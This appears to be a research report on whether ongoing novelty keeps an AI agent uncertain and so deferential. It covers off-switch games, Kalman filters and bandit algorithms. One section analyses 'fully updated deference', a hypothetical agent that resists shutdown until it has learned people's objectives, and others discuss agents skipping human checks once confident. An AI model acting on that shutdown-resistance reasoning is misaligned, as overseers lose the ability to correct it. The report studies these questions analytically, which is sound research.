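# Does a changing, open world keep an agent uncertain and therefore cautious?

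## The argument that a changing world keeps an agent uncertain

An artificial agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Designers can make an agent careful by writing fixed limits into it or by leaving it uncertain. An agent that does not know exactly what its users want, or how its surroundings will respond, has a reason to stop, ask, or choose a safe option. With this second approach, nobody needs to list every danger in advance. But an agent that is careful only because it lacks knowledge should become less careful as it learns.

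One answer to this difficulty is that a changing world keeps the agent uncertain. People invent things, rare accidents happen and adversaries search for gaps, so the agent keeps meeting situations it has never modeled. It would therefore always have more to learn and a reason to be careful. Parts of this answer have serious support, but it is much less clear whether they fit together.

### How learning removes the reason to defer

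A small game between a human and a robot gives the idea its best-known formal shape. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the robot three choices: act at once, propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off, or switch itself off. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but does not know how good the action is. Let U stand for the action's value to the human, with zero for a robot that is off. If the human allows exactly those actions whose value is zero or more, then proposing beats the better of the other two choices by

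Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }.

When the action looks good on average, Δ equals the right-hand term, which is the chance that the action does harm multiplied by the average size of that harm. The robot's incentive to defer to the human is therefore the harm it expects the human to prevent.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of Rob, a robot assistant that can book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright has an expected value of 10. Asking first has an expected value of 18, because Alice will approve with probability 0.6 and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If Rob is more confident that the booking is good for Alice, with a range from −10 to 90, booking outright has an expected value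 of 40 and asking first 40.5. The gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5, and it disappears once the whole range lies above zero.

Even a small chance of a misleading answer can cancel a gain that small. Neth adds a probability that Alice's answer misleads, because she misspeaks or Rob mishears. If that probability is above about 1.2 percent, the confident Rob does better by booking without asking. By the same calculation, the threshold for the doubtful Rob is about 31 percent, so a more confident Rob tolerates far less human error.

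Critics of the approach took this to its limit and called the result the problem of fully updated deference. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, raised the problem in response to CHAI, the alignment group Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley.

The problem in its original form concerns an agent that assigns probabilities to several candidate objectives and believes that people know which one is right. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three equally likely candidates. The agent would score 10 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, while people left to themselves would score 6 whichever is right. Accepting shutdown therefore yields 6, compared with an average of 3.3 for acting on a guess. The agent can do better than either by staying on, watching people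 until it can infer the right objective from their behavior, and then pursuing that objective itself for a score close to 10. An agent that foresees this will resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning.

Making the right objective impossible to learn does not give an agent a reason to defer to people. The agent has reason to trust people with a decision only if their behavior tracks the right objective, and in that case it can learn the objective by watching them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that an agent unable to learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain that its reward is the average of the candidate rewards. An agent therefore has reason to defer only when it lacks information that someone else can supply.

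Defenders reply that the original example is unfair because its agent gives zero probability to the objective that people actually have. They argue that if an agent gives that objective some probability, learns everything, and still refuses shutdown, it does so because shutdown really would leave people worse off. On this view, two more ordinary problems remain. The prior (the probabilities held before any evidence) may leave out the truth, and building agents with accurate beliefs may be a competitive disadvantage when developers mostly reward effective action. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post about games of this type, similarly argues that human irrationality does little damage if the agent knows precisely how people err, and that the damage in the fully updated limit comes from getting that model wrong.

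The reply is sound, but accepting it means losing the protection against a wrong prior that many researchers wanted from deference. If that protection ends once the evidence is in, somebody must still specify a way of learning human values that gives the right answer with unlimited data. There is room for optimism only if that limit is a long way off. In the forum exchange *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a commenter who does not find the problem very compelling still grants that uncertainty about the objective matters only while there is information left to gain. A world that always offered something new to learn would seem to meet that condition permanently.

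### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of change

Someone tossing a coin of unknown bias is uncertain about how strongly it favors heads and about how the next toss will land. Uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, meaning that more observation or better modeling could remove it. For a roughly fair coin, the estimated chance of heads is typically off by about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and by half a point after 10,000. Uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the outcomes themselves and more observation does not remove it.

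Now suppose someone sometimes swaps the coin for another between tosses. An observer who knows both coins and how often swaps happen is uncertain only about which coin is on the table now. This is state uncertainty, which means not knowing the present value of something that changes, even when one knows the rule by which it changes. An observer who doesn't know how the swaps work or what other coins there are has rule uncertainty, which means not knowing the rule by which the world works or changes. Swapping can keep the observer uncertain about the state indefinitely, even after the observer has learned the rule completely.

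The swaps make the coin game a nonstationary environment, where the relation between actions, observations and outcomes changes over time. Such change can be quite limited. In the model from *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a human's preference may change from round to round, and an assistant sees only the human's actions. But every preference comes from a specified set, and the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins.

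Unmodeled novelty is a more extreme kind of change, in which the agent meets a situation that none of its hypotheses describes, as when somebody replaces the coin with a die. Many mathematical guarantees for learning agents rule it out by assuming realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a fixed set of hypotheses and shifts them as evidence arrives, so if none of its hypotheses includes a die, no amount of evidence will lead it to consider one.

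In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options and must learn their average rewards by trying them, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Information gain is the total amount an agent has learned from its observations about the unknown features of its environment. If there are only a few slot machines and they never change, the gambler learns less from each further pull.

Some papers also use the term Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, but they define it differently. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) treat it as a third kind of uncertainty, alongside epistemic and aleatoric, that covers events whose probability nobody can calculate. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) treats it as another name for epistemic uncertainty. The difference matters because Samothrakis and colleagues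 expect a well-adapted game player's epistemic uncertainty to drop to zero with enough play. "Unmodeled novelty" is the safer term here because it refers to something that happens in the world and leaves open whether the agent becomes uncertain as a result.

### The argument and its defenders

Stated as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. The world keeps producing situations that the agent has not modeled.
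2. When it does, the agent's epistemic uncertainty returns.
3. Returning uncertainty sustains caution.

If all three hold, the agent never reaches the fully updated state and never loses its reason to be cautious. No author states the whole argument. This report combines parts that different people defend, often for other purposes.

The claim that the world supplies endless novelty has the most support. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) traces novelty to billions of creative agents who keep adding products, organizations, software and ideas to a connected world. Deployed AI systems also contribute, because their outputs change the digital environment that everyone else then adjusts to. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) describes "an endless supply of novelty" and distinguishes open-ended environments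 from merely complex ones, because a closed system can be complex without ever producing anything truly new. Adversaries are another source of novelty. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, describes unknown unknowns as the real threat in many security problems, with previously unseen software exploits as the standard example.

Samothrakis and colleagues want to build such a world. They define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one whose transitions, rewards, actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. Their example is a chess game in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop or a king. In the benchmark they propose, an agent trains on ordinary chess, moves on to variants with shuffled starting positions or new pieces, and then has to play poker or backgammon after only five or ten demonstration games. The agent knows neither which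 game it is in nor which games are possible.

Real novelty of this kind may be rare. Lehman and colleagues concede that for much everyday work, broad training data may cover enough similar situations that an agent does not need to cope with the unforeseen. If novelty is endless but rare, an agent could spend most of its time confident, with almost nothing to gain from deferring, and a surprise once a year would do little to make it cautious on the other days.

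The step from novelty to uncertainty is much weaker, and it faces a logical difficulty before any engineering one. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show that under the standard logical treatment of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are propositions he is unaware of. They resolve this by appealing to induction. Someone who has often been surprised, and who sees how limited other people's awareness is, can reasonably conclude that she is unaware of something too.

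An agent could reason in the same way and treat its past surprises as grounds for a constant suspicion that its model is incomplete. But this suspicion would apply equally to every situation, whereas the argument depends on uncertainty that rises when the agent encounters something new.

Machine learning research gives good reason to doubt that unfamiliar inputs make a system uncertain. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists "Uncertainty is not predictive of the open set" as a forgotten lesson, where the open set means inputs of kinds absent from a system's training data. *Wild Patterns* warns that a system can misclassify, with high confidence, an input quite unlike its training data.

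Lehman and colleagues illustrate the failure with mushrooms. An agent has learned to tell edible from deadly species by the size and thickness of the cap. It then meets an unknown species whose measurements resemble those of edible ones. A neural network interpolates and may well recommend eating it. The sensible choice is to leave it alone, because the species is new and eating it could be fatal. But the species is new in features that the agent does not measure, so the agent's calculation may show no uncertainty. Samothrakis and colleagues expect a change of rules in mid-game to raise a trained player's epistemic uncertainty, and over many games it surely would. However, the player may first discover the change to the rook by losing a piece. That is tolerable in chess, but an agent killed by a mushroom cannot use what it has learned.

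The link from uncertainty to caution has the most mathematics behind it, starting with the off-switch game. Russell, in an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, proposes building AI around the machine's uncertainty about the true objective, arguing that this makes machines more robust, controllable and deferential. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. The argument needs modeled uncertainty to be sufficient for staying under supervision, but this result shows only that it is necessary.

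Economists have reached a similar rule without any robots. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2013), Grant and Quiggin treat the precautionary principle, the preference for safe options in environmental policy, as a rule of thumb for people who face unfavorable surprises. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) restates their decision problem as an inequality. Lump everything that the decision-maker has not listed into one residual state, and give it a weight μ(r). The safe option wins if

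μ(r) · δ > A,

where δ is the least amount by which the safe option does better in the residual state, and A is the risky option's weighted advantage across the listed states. If A is 2 and δ is 50, any weight above 4 percent is enough.

This is perhaps the closest any formal work comes to making the whole argument. A long run without surprises would presumably lower μ(r), a new surprise would raise it, and the choice would shift accordingly. But to use the rule, a decision-maker needs δ, a bound on how the two options compare in circumstances that nobody has described.

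Two objections to the link from uncertainty to caution do not depend on such details. Neth observes that asking for guidance is attractive to an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, but that agents of other designs can rationally turn down free information. These include agents with imprecise probabilities, which some researchers favor for situations where evidence is too thin to support exact numbers. An agent designed to account for possibilities missing from its model could therefore sometimes prefer not to ask.

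The other objection is that the deference results are about uncertainty over human preferences, while the novelty in the argument is mostly in the world, such as new rules, new species and new attacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly address this in a footnote. They point out that even a robot that knew the human's preferences perfectly might lack some key fact that the human has, and choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous. Uncertainty about the world can thus justify deference if the human knows more, but that is often doubtful in a truly new situation. A person who has never seen the mushroom either can tell the agent to leave it alone, but has no better idea of whether it is poisonous.

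### Four questions for each case

Each premise can fail independently of the others, so a case that supports one may count against another. Four questions distinguish the premises in a mathematical model, an experiment, a deployed system or a contest with an adversary.

1. Does the environment keep producing something unlearned? Change alone does not settle this. A coin that somebody swaps by a known rule changes forever and teaches nothing new after a while.

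2. Does the agent's own uncertainty rise when it does? What counts is the agent's internal estimate at the time. An outside observer's view that the agent ought to have been unsure is no substitute, and neither is a correction that arrives after the damage.

3. Does the novelty signal separate what is harmful from what is harmless? A novelty signal is a score, flag or request by which a system reports that it may be outside what it knows. Most new things are harmless. Lehman and colleagues mention self-driving cars that falter at a plastic bag blowing across the road, or at traffic lights riding on the back of a trailer. A signal that responds to every oddity is no more use than one that stays silent, since its operators will learn to ignore it.

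4. Does the cautious action protect at a bearable cost when repeated? A cautious action is stopping, declining, choosing a known safe option or asking for help because of uncertainty. Help comes from a mentor, a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose an action for it, and the query rate is the share of time steps on which the agent asks. The off-switch game lasts one round and asking is free. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* drops both assumptions. If the robot checks before every step, the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the job, and a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug is practically useless. A robot that weighs the cost of asking will therefore sometimes act on an uncertain plan without consulting anybody. Stopping has its price too, and in some places a machine that has stopped is itself the hazard.

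## An agent tracking a quantity that drifts

In the simplest model where an agent's uncertainty never vanishes, a single hidden value keeps moving. For example, an agent pilots a riverboat over a sandbar, and the depth over the bar takes a random step up or down each night as the sand shifts. The agent measures the depth with a sounding line at each crossing, and the reading is always somewhat wrong. The nightly step has variance q, and the reading error has variance r. Variance is the average squared deviation, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical deviation. If q = 0.01 and r = 1, in square feet, the depth typically changes by a tenth of a foot a night and a reading is typically off by a foot.

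### Why the uncertainty levels off

Suppose the agent knows q and r, and let M be the variance of its belief about the depth just before a reading. A Bayesian agent weights its old estimate and the new reading by their reliability, which leaves it with a variance of

P = Mr / (M + r).

The next night's step adds q. The uncertainty stops changing once a reading removes exactly as much variance as a night adds, so that M − P = q. Substituting for P gives M² = q(M + r), and the positive solution is

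M = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2.

After a reading, the variance is M − q. Engineers call this updating method the Kalman filter and use it to track moving things from noisy measurements. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) has the same expression for M in a filter that follows the changing rate of a stream of events. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitor for deployed AI systems. It treats the risk from a system's data, hardware and models as slowly changing hidden states. In the simplest case, the monitor's variance after an observation is also M − q.

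For the sandbar, M is 0.105 and M − q is 0.095. The agent comes close to that floor after about 30 readings and stays there. If the depth were fixed, the variance after n readings would be about r/n, or 0.001 after 1,000. On the drifting bar, the agent never knows more than somebody who has taken ten or eleven readings of a fixed depth, because the bar has moved since its older readings. M is close to √(qr) when q is small, so slowing the drift by cutting q a hundredfold cuts the remaining variance only about tenfold.

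All of this is state uncertainty, since the agent has known the rule of change from the first day. The formulas for M and P contain no readings, so a surprising reading changes the agent's estimate of the depth but leaves it no more uncertain than an expected reading would. The argument from a changing world depends on uncertainty returning when something new happens, but in this model, uncertainty is the same whatever the agent observes.

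Constant uncertainty does not produce constant caution either. Suppose the drifting quantity is the value of an action to a human who knows that value, as in the off-switch game, where the robot's incentive to defer is the harm it expects the human to prevent. With a variance of 0.095, that incentive is 0.12 if the robot estimates the value at zero, 0.007 if it estimates 0.5, and 0.00005 if it estimates 1. A value that starts at zero and drifts at this rate will typically be 3.2 away from zero after 1,000 steps, with about a one in eight chance of being within 0.5 of zero. So most of the time the robot has almost nothing to gain by deferring, even though it is as uncertain as before.

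### An agent that assumes nothing changes

Suppose the bar drifts as before but the agent believes its depth is fixed. The agent averages all its readings and calculates a variance of r/n, which is 0.001 after 1,000 readings. But a step the bar takes after day j is missing from the first j readings, which make up a fraction j/n of the average, so that step adds q(j/n)² to the expected squared error. All the steps together add about qn/3, or 3.3 at n = 1,000. The agent therefore believes its typical error is about 0.03 feet when it is actually about 1.8 feet. From about day 300 onward, it would do better to discard its earlier readings and use only the latest one.

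An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume drift where there is none. It then reports a variance of 0.095 forever, although its actual squared error settles near 0.05. A plain average would have reduced that error to 0.001.

| The depth | The agent assumes | Variance it reports at n = 1,000 | Its real squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| drifts | drift | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| drifts | no change | 0.001 | 3.3 |
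| is fixed | drift | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| is fixed | no change | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The reported variance depends only on what the agent assumes, so persistent uncertainty comes from the agent's model of change. Change in the world has no effect on that uncertainty unless the model already allows for change. Psychologists who fit the same filter to human choices interpret it this way. In *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, the drift variance represents the volatility a participant assumes, and it sets how fast the participant keeps learning in the long run.

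The overconfident agent receives evidence of its mistake. By day 1,000, its prediction errors have a variance of about 4.3, when it expects about 1. But if every hypothesis it considers has a fixed depth and a known reading error, it can only attribute these errors to chance. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, simulated an agent of this type on a bandit problem with two options. One option had the higher average reward but changed quickly, while the other changed slowly. The agent, which assumed both rewards were fixed, gradually almost stopped choosing the slow option, while several methods that allowed for change kept returning to it.

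### Avoidance that maintains itself

Suppose now that the boat can also take a long detour around the bar. The agent gets a reading only when it crosses the bar, so each day on the detour adds q to its variance, with no reading to reduce it. After 50 straight days on the detour, the variance has grown from 0.095 to about 0.6.

How the agent responds to the extra uncertainty depends on its decision rule. Suppose the boat needs 4 feet of water and a few low readings have left the agent with an estimate of 3.5. A pessimistic agent might plan for a depth two standard deviations below its estimate, which is 2.9 feet at first and 2.0 feet after 50 days. But by the agent's own beliefs, the chance that the bar is deep enough has risen from 5 percent to 26 percent over that time. The agent becomes more wary of the crossing even though it is more likely to be usable, and it never takes the reading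 that could correct its estimate.

Researchers developed this kind of pessimism for algorithms that learn from a fixed set of past data, where it is well justified. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how these algorithms subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action, with a larger penalty where the data are thinner. Such an algorithm may pass over an excellent action that the data barely cover, but it has no way to collect more data. The riverboat agent can collect more data but doesn't. The standard strategy for agents that can gather their own data is to add a margin for uncertainty instead, so that they try actions they know little about. Uncertainty therefore keeps an agent cautious only if the agent's decision rule penalizes uncertainty. With the same margin of two standard deviations, an optimistic pilot would plan for 4.1 feet on the first day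 and steer for the bar, with a 95 percent chance of running aground.

The low estimate that starts the avoidance need not come from faulty reasoning. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the general pattern the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Learners repeat what has worked, so they give up on options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones.

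In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) describes a learner that twice tries an option whose payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner then tries the option ten more times if the first two payoffs average above zero, and only once more otherwise. Early bad luck therefore affects the final average more than early good luck does, because fewer later payoffs dilute it. The final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is below zero 59 percent of the time. Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average, but under Denrell's assumptions most of these learners still underestimate the option.

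In Denrell's example, the option never changes and a low opinion of it persists. If the option drifts, a pessimistic agent's opinion of it gets worse while the agent avoids it, even without new evidence. This decline has a limit in practice, since after 1,000 days on the detour the riverboat agent would be planning for a depth of about minus 3 feet, which is impossible. If something pulls the depth back toward a usual level, the variance of a neglected crossing levels off and the agent stops growing warier, though it still has no reason to return.

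AI systems that search for better AI systems already show the basic effect. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, studied a loop in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the software around another model that answers questions about videos. The loop built on about 77 percent of the versions that beat the current best on a test set, but on only 8 percent of the rest. Of the dropped versions that the researchers checked on fresh questions, 37 percent were better than the version they had lost to. In two runs with the same settings, the loop tried giving the video model more frames. The model then answered ten more questions correctly in one run and ten fewer in the other. After the loss, the loop recorded in its memory that the idea was exhausted and never used more than 16 frames again. Across 12 runs, those that stayed near 16 frames finished 2.7 percentage points lower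 on fresh questions than the others. Nothing was drifting here, so a few repeated trials would have been enough to correct the mistake.

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a related failure called exploration paralysis. An agent keeps replanning and adjusting its position within the area it knows, and never crosses into the unknown area where its objective lies. Suggested remedies include an explicit reward for gaining information and rules that commit the agent to a step once it has begun. These remedies have drawbacks. Denrell and March point out that making learners slower or less precise encourages them to try new things but also makes them stick longer with options that really are bad. For the riverboat, the best remedy is to explore without risking the vessel, for instance by sending somebody ahead in a rowing boat with a sounding line.

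In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert ran two experiments in which the payoff of a risky option changed over time. Contrary to the hot stove effect, the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk, and participants responded to how likely the payoffs were to change. A person who thinks a bad option may have improved has reason to try it again, which is the sensible response to the 26 percent chance that the pessimistic pilot ignores.

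Designers who want lasting pessimism can also impose it directly. *SHAPO* (2026), a method for training agents to explore safely, compares letting the margin for uncertainty collapse as data accumulate with holding it fixed. The argument for fixing it is that an agent's real uncertainty persists when the world changes or is partly hidden. That may well be true, but the agent then stays careful because a designer chose the margin, which is again a limit written by hand.

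### Paying for knowledge that does not last

A reading of the sandbar stays useful for a week or two. Liu and colleagues give an example in which information goes out of date almost at once. At every step, an agent tosses one of two coins and earns a dollar if it lands heads. The first coin lands heads 99 percent of the time, and the agent knows this. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. After each step, there is a 99 percent chance that the second coin is replaced with a new one from the bag, without the agent seeing. One toss shows which kind of coin the second one is, but seeing heads raises the chance of heads on its next toss only from 50 to 50.5 percent. The best policy is to always toss the first coin, which earns an average of 99 cents a step.

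Thompson sampling, a popular method for bandit problems, does much worse. At each step the agent draws one plausible value for every option from its current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest draw. Poorly known options sometimes get high draws, so the agent tries them. In a fixed world the draws settle down as the agent learns, and it stops wasting turns on inferior options. With the swapped coin they never settle, because the agent's uncertainty returns immediately after every toss. The agent draws "always heads" for the second coin at least 49.5 percent of the time. That draw beats 0.99, so the agent spends about half its turns on a coin that pays 50 cents on average. Liu and colleagues show that it earns at most 75 cents a step.

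More coins make this worse. Suppose there are 500 swapped coins, and only 1 percent of the coins in the bag land heads. The chance that at least one swapped coin gets an "always heads" draw is above 99 percent, so the agent almost never tosses the reliable coin. As the number of coins grows, its earnings fall to 2 cents a step or less. Permanent uncertainty therefore makes this agent gamble constantly, even though it made the pessimistic pilot timid.

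What Thompson sampling overlooks is how long information stays useful. Liu and colleagues call this information durability, meaning the degree to which an observation now changes what the agent should expect later. Their alternative, predictive sampling, changes what the agent draws. Instead of drawing a plausible value for each option as it is now, the agent

1. draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards from its beliefs,
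2. works out what reward it would expect from each option now if that future were the true one, and
3. chooses the option with the highest expected reward.

If an option hardly changes, its future rewards are strong evidence about its present reward, so the expectations in the second step vary widely from draw to draw and the agent explores. That evidence is weak for an option that changes constantly, and the expectations stay close to the average. In the two-coin game, the expectations for the swapped coin always lie between 0.245 and 0.755, below the reliable coin's 0.99, so predictive sampling tosses the reliable coin every time. In an unchanging world, predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

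Predictive sampling also applies to gradual drift. Liu and colleagues consider rewards that drift but are pulled back toward an average. A number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of today's deviation from that average carries over to tomorrow. Suppose an agent has long neglected two options, one with a γ of 0.9 and the other with a γ of 0.1, and each has a variance of 1 and a reading error of variance 1. By their formula, predictive sampling draws its samples with 56 percent of the option's variance for the first and only half a percent for the second. The agent is equally ignorant about both options but treats only the first as worth investigating. In simulations lasting 2,000 steps, predictive sampling explored less than three other methods designed for changing rewards and earned more than any of them.

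*Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of predictive sampling that uses neural networks. It beat the leading alternatives on two sets of recommendation data, one covering a week and the other two months. The original method needs to know how the rewards change, and it does not always respond to how long information stays useful. If an option's reward is free of noise and resets at fixed intervals, predictive sampling treats that option as Thompson sampling would at most steps.

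The two-coin game is awkward for the argument from a changing world because the agent stays very uncertain but would gain little from resolving its uncertainty. It can never predict the second coin more than slightly better than chance. Suppose a helper offered to reveal how that coin would land before each toss. Half the time the agent would switch and earn a dollar instead of an expected 99 cents, so the help is worth half a cent a step. If help costs more than that, the agent will keep declining it, however long its uncertainty lasts.

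### Learning the rate of change and detecting jumps

So far the agent has either known how fast the world changes or wrongly assumed that it does not change. It can also estimate the rate. The difference between two readings of the sandbar taken k days apart has variance 2r + kq. For readings one day apart, the variance is 2.01, almost the same as the 2 for a fixed bar, but for readings 100 days apart it is 3. An agent with a long enough record can therefore tell drift from reading error.

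Drift and noise are easy to confuse when the record is short. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* points out that they call for opposite responses to a surprising reading. The agent should learn quickly from the reading if the bar has moved, but largely discount it if it is merely noisy. The method in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* keeps the Kalman filter but replaces the constant q with a running estimate, which it adjusts after every observation according to how far the hidden value seems to have moved. The agent's uncertainty now responds to events, so an agent that starts by assuming almost no drift, the most dangerous case in the table above, can discover that it was wrong.

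Other systems learn the pattern of change before they start work. The method in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) learns how a model's parameters tend to move from recorded examples of changing conditions, so nobody has to set the rule by hand. Its tests include wireless receivers whose channels vary over time. An agent of this kind is prepared for change that resembles the recordings. In either approach, an agent that learns a stable rule of change is no longer uncertain about the rule and has only an irreducible uncertainty about the current state.

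Sudden jumps need different treatment. Suppose a flood scours 3 feet out of the sandbar overnight. The ordinary filter gives each new reading a weight of about 9.5 percent, so after ten readings its estimate is still off by about 1.1 feet, yet its reported variance stays at 0.095 throughout. For a bandit problem with six changing options, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, therefore separate three things a learner can be unsure of: what payoff chance will produce, how accurate its estimate of an option is, and whether the option has just jumped.

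*ARCADE* (2025), a method for controlling robots, acts on suspicions of the last type. While it detects no change, the controller updates normally and its uncertainty shrinks. When it detects a jump, it discounts what it learned earlier by a set factor, which widens its uncertainty again without erasing all of that learning. Of the examples in this section, this is the closest to the uncertainty the argument describes, because it rises in response to an event.

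But the agent's uncertainty rises only if the detector fires. Suppose the riverboat agent flags any reading more than three standard deviations from its prediction. It will raise a false alarm about once in 370 readings. On the first reading after a jump, it will catch the 3-foot jump only 44 percent of the time and a 1-foot jump about 2 percent of the time. A lower threshold catches more jumps but raises more false alarms. After a detected jump, the uncertainty of ARCADE's controller shrinks again in inverse proportion to the number of new observations. If jumps come once in 1,000 steps, the controller will spend most of the time between them about as confident as an agent that believes nothing ever changes.

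## A bandit problem with no end of things to learn

The sandbar keeps an agent uncertain about one quantity because that quantity keeps changing. A world that never changed could also keep an agent uncertain if it held more facts than the agent could ever learn. Most bandit problems that researchers study don't contain that much to learn.

### How quickly information runs out

Write θ for the unknown features of an environment and H for everything the agent has done and observed in T steps. The agent's information gain is

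γ = I(θ; H),

where I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If an agent's belief about a number follows a bell curve, each nat it gains divides the curve's standard deviation by about 2.7.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, prove limits on this quantity for several standard bandit problems. In the simplest, a one-dimensional linear bandit, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1, and its average reward is that number times an unknown θ. If θ and the noise in the rewards both have a variance of 1, no agent can gain more than

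½ ln(1 + T) + ½

nats in T steps. That is about 4 nats after 1,000 steps and 7.4 after a million, so the limit rises by only 3.5 nats over the last 999,000 steps. With more unknowns the limit is higher, but it still grows only with the logarithm of T. The same is true of any fixed number of slot machines whose payoffs have normally distributed noise.

### Information that improves choices

An agent can also learn a great deal that is of no use to it. Zhu and Van Roy therefore measure how much information a good choice requires. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ as the least information about the environment that a choice must carry to earn ρ on average:

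B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

Suppose one of two slot machines always pays a dollar and the other pays nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one that pays. An agent can earn 50 cents on average with no information, by guessing. Earning 75 cents on average requires 0.13 nats of information, and earning the full dollar every time requires 0.69 nats, or one bit.

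Zhu and Van Roy test an environment by taking the bit-equivalent of the reward an agent expects at each step and averaging it over the first T steps. The environment is open-ended if some agent can make that average grow at least in proportion to T. The average cannot exceed the information gain, because an agent's choices cannot reflect information it does not have. Any environment where information gain grows only logarithmically is therefore not open-ended.

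Some environments supply unlimited information and still don't keep an agent uncertain about what to do. Suppose there are ten slot machines, and each always pays its own fixed amount between 0 and 1. A single pull reveals that amount to endless decimal places, which counts as infinite information. But the agent only has to decide which machine to use, and that takes at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

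Having infinitely many machines does not help if their average payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution. After T steps the agent has tried at most T machines, and naming the best of them takes at most ln T nats. If the averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 99 machines has an expected average of 0.99. The agent still knows nothing about infinitely many others, but they can add only 0.01 to its expected payoff per pull.

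| Environment | Most information an agent can gain in 1,000 steps | Most information its choices can use | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten machines, noisy payoffs (unit variances) | about 35 nats | 2.3 nats | no |
| Ten machines, exact payoffs | infinite | 2.3 nats | no |
| Endless independent machines, exact payoffs | infinite | 6.9 nats | no |

### The insatiable linear bandit

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that passes their test, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. It resembles a control panel with infinitely many switches. While a switch is on, it adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward at every step. The amounts are independent, with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. The agent may turn on any finite number of switches, and it sees only the total reward plus some noise.

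Only about 16 percent of the switches increase the reward. Knowing a switch's value lets the agent turn it on only if it helps, which adds 0.083 to the reward per step on average. Knowing the first 1,000 switches therefore adds about 83 per step, and knowing the first 2,000 adds about 167. Because the switches are independent, experience with old ones doesn't help the agent predict new ones. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, so the agent's reward can keep rising only if it keeps learning. A version with limited rewards, in which each step either succeeds or fails, is also open-ended.

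Thompson sampling, which draws a value for each switch from the agent's beliefs and acts as if those values were true, has no valid choice here. The drawn value for each untried switch is positive with probability 0.16, and there are infinitely many untried switches, so infinitely many draws are positive. The rules allow the agent to turn on only finitely many switches, and any finite set would look better with one more. Limiting the agent to the first M switches gives it a valid choice, but it performs terribly. At the start it turns on about 0.16M switches whose true values average −1, so with 1,000 switches it expects to lose about 159 a step.

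A permanent limit on the number of switches also limits the information the agent can use to 0.69 nats per switch. Zhu and Van Roy therefore raise the limit gradually. Their agent works in periods of doubling length and runs Thompson sampling on a number of switches that grows in proportion to the period's length. The constants in their proof allow at most about one switch for every 18,000 steps, although such constants are usually very conservative. At that pace, the agent's reward per step eventually grows in proportion to time, and no agent can achieve a faster rate of growth.

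This agent always has more to learn, but it isn't cautious. If rewards had no noise, trying a new switch once would reduce the agent's reward by 1 on average and then add 0.083 at every later step, so the gains would make up for the loss after about 12 more steps. An agent with a long future should therefore keep trying switches that are probably harmful.

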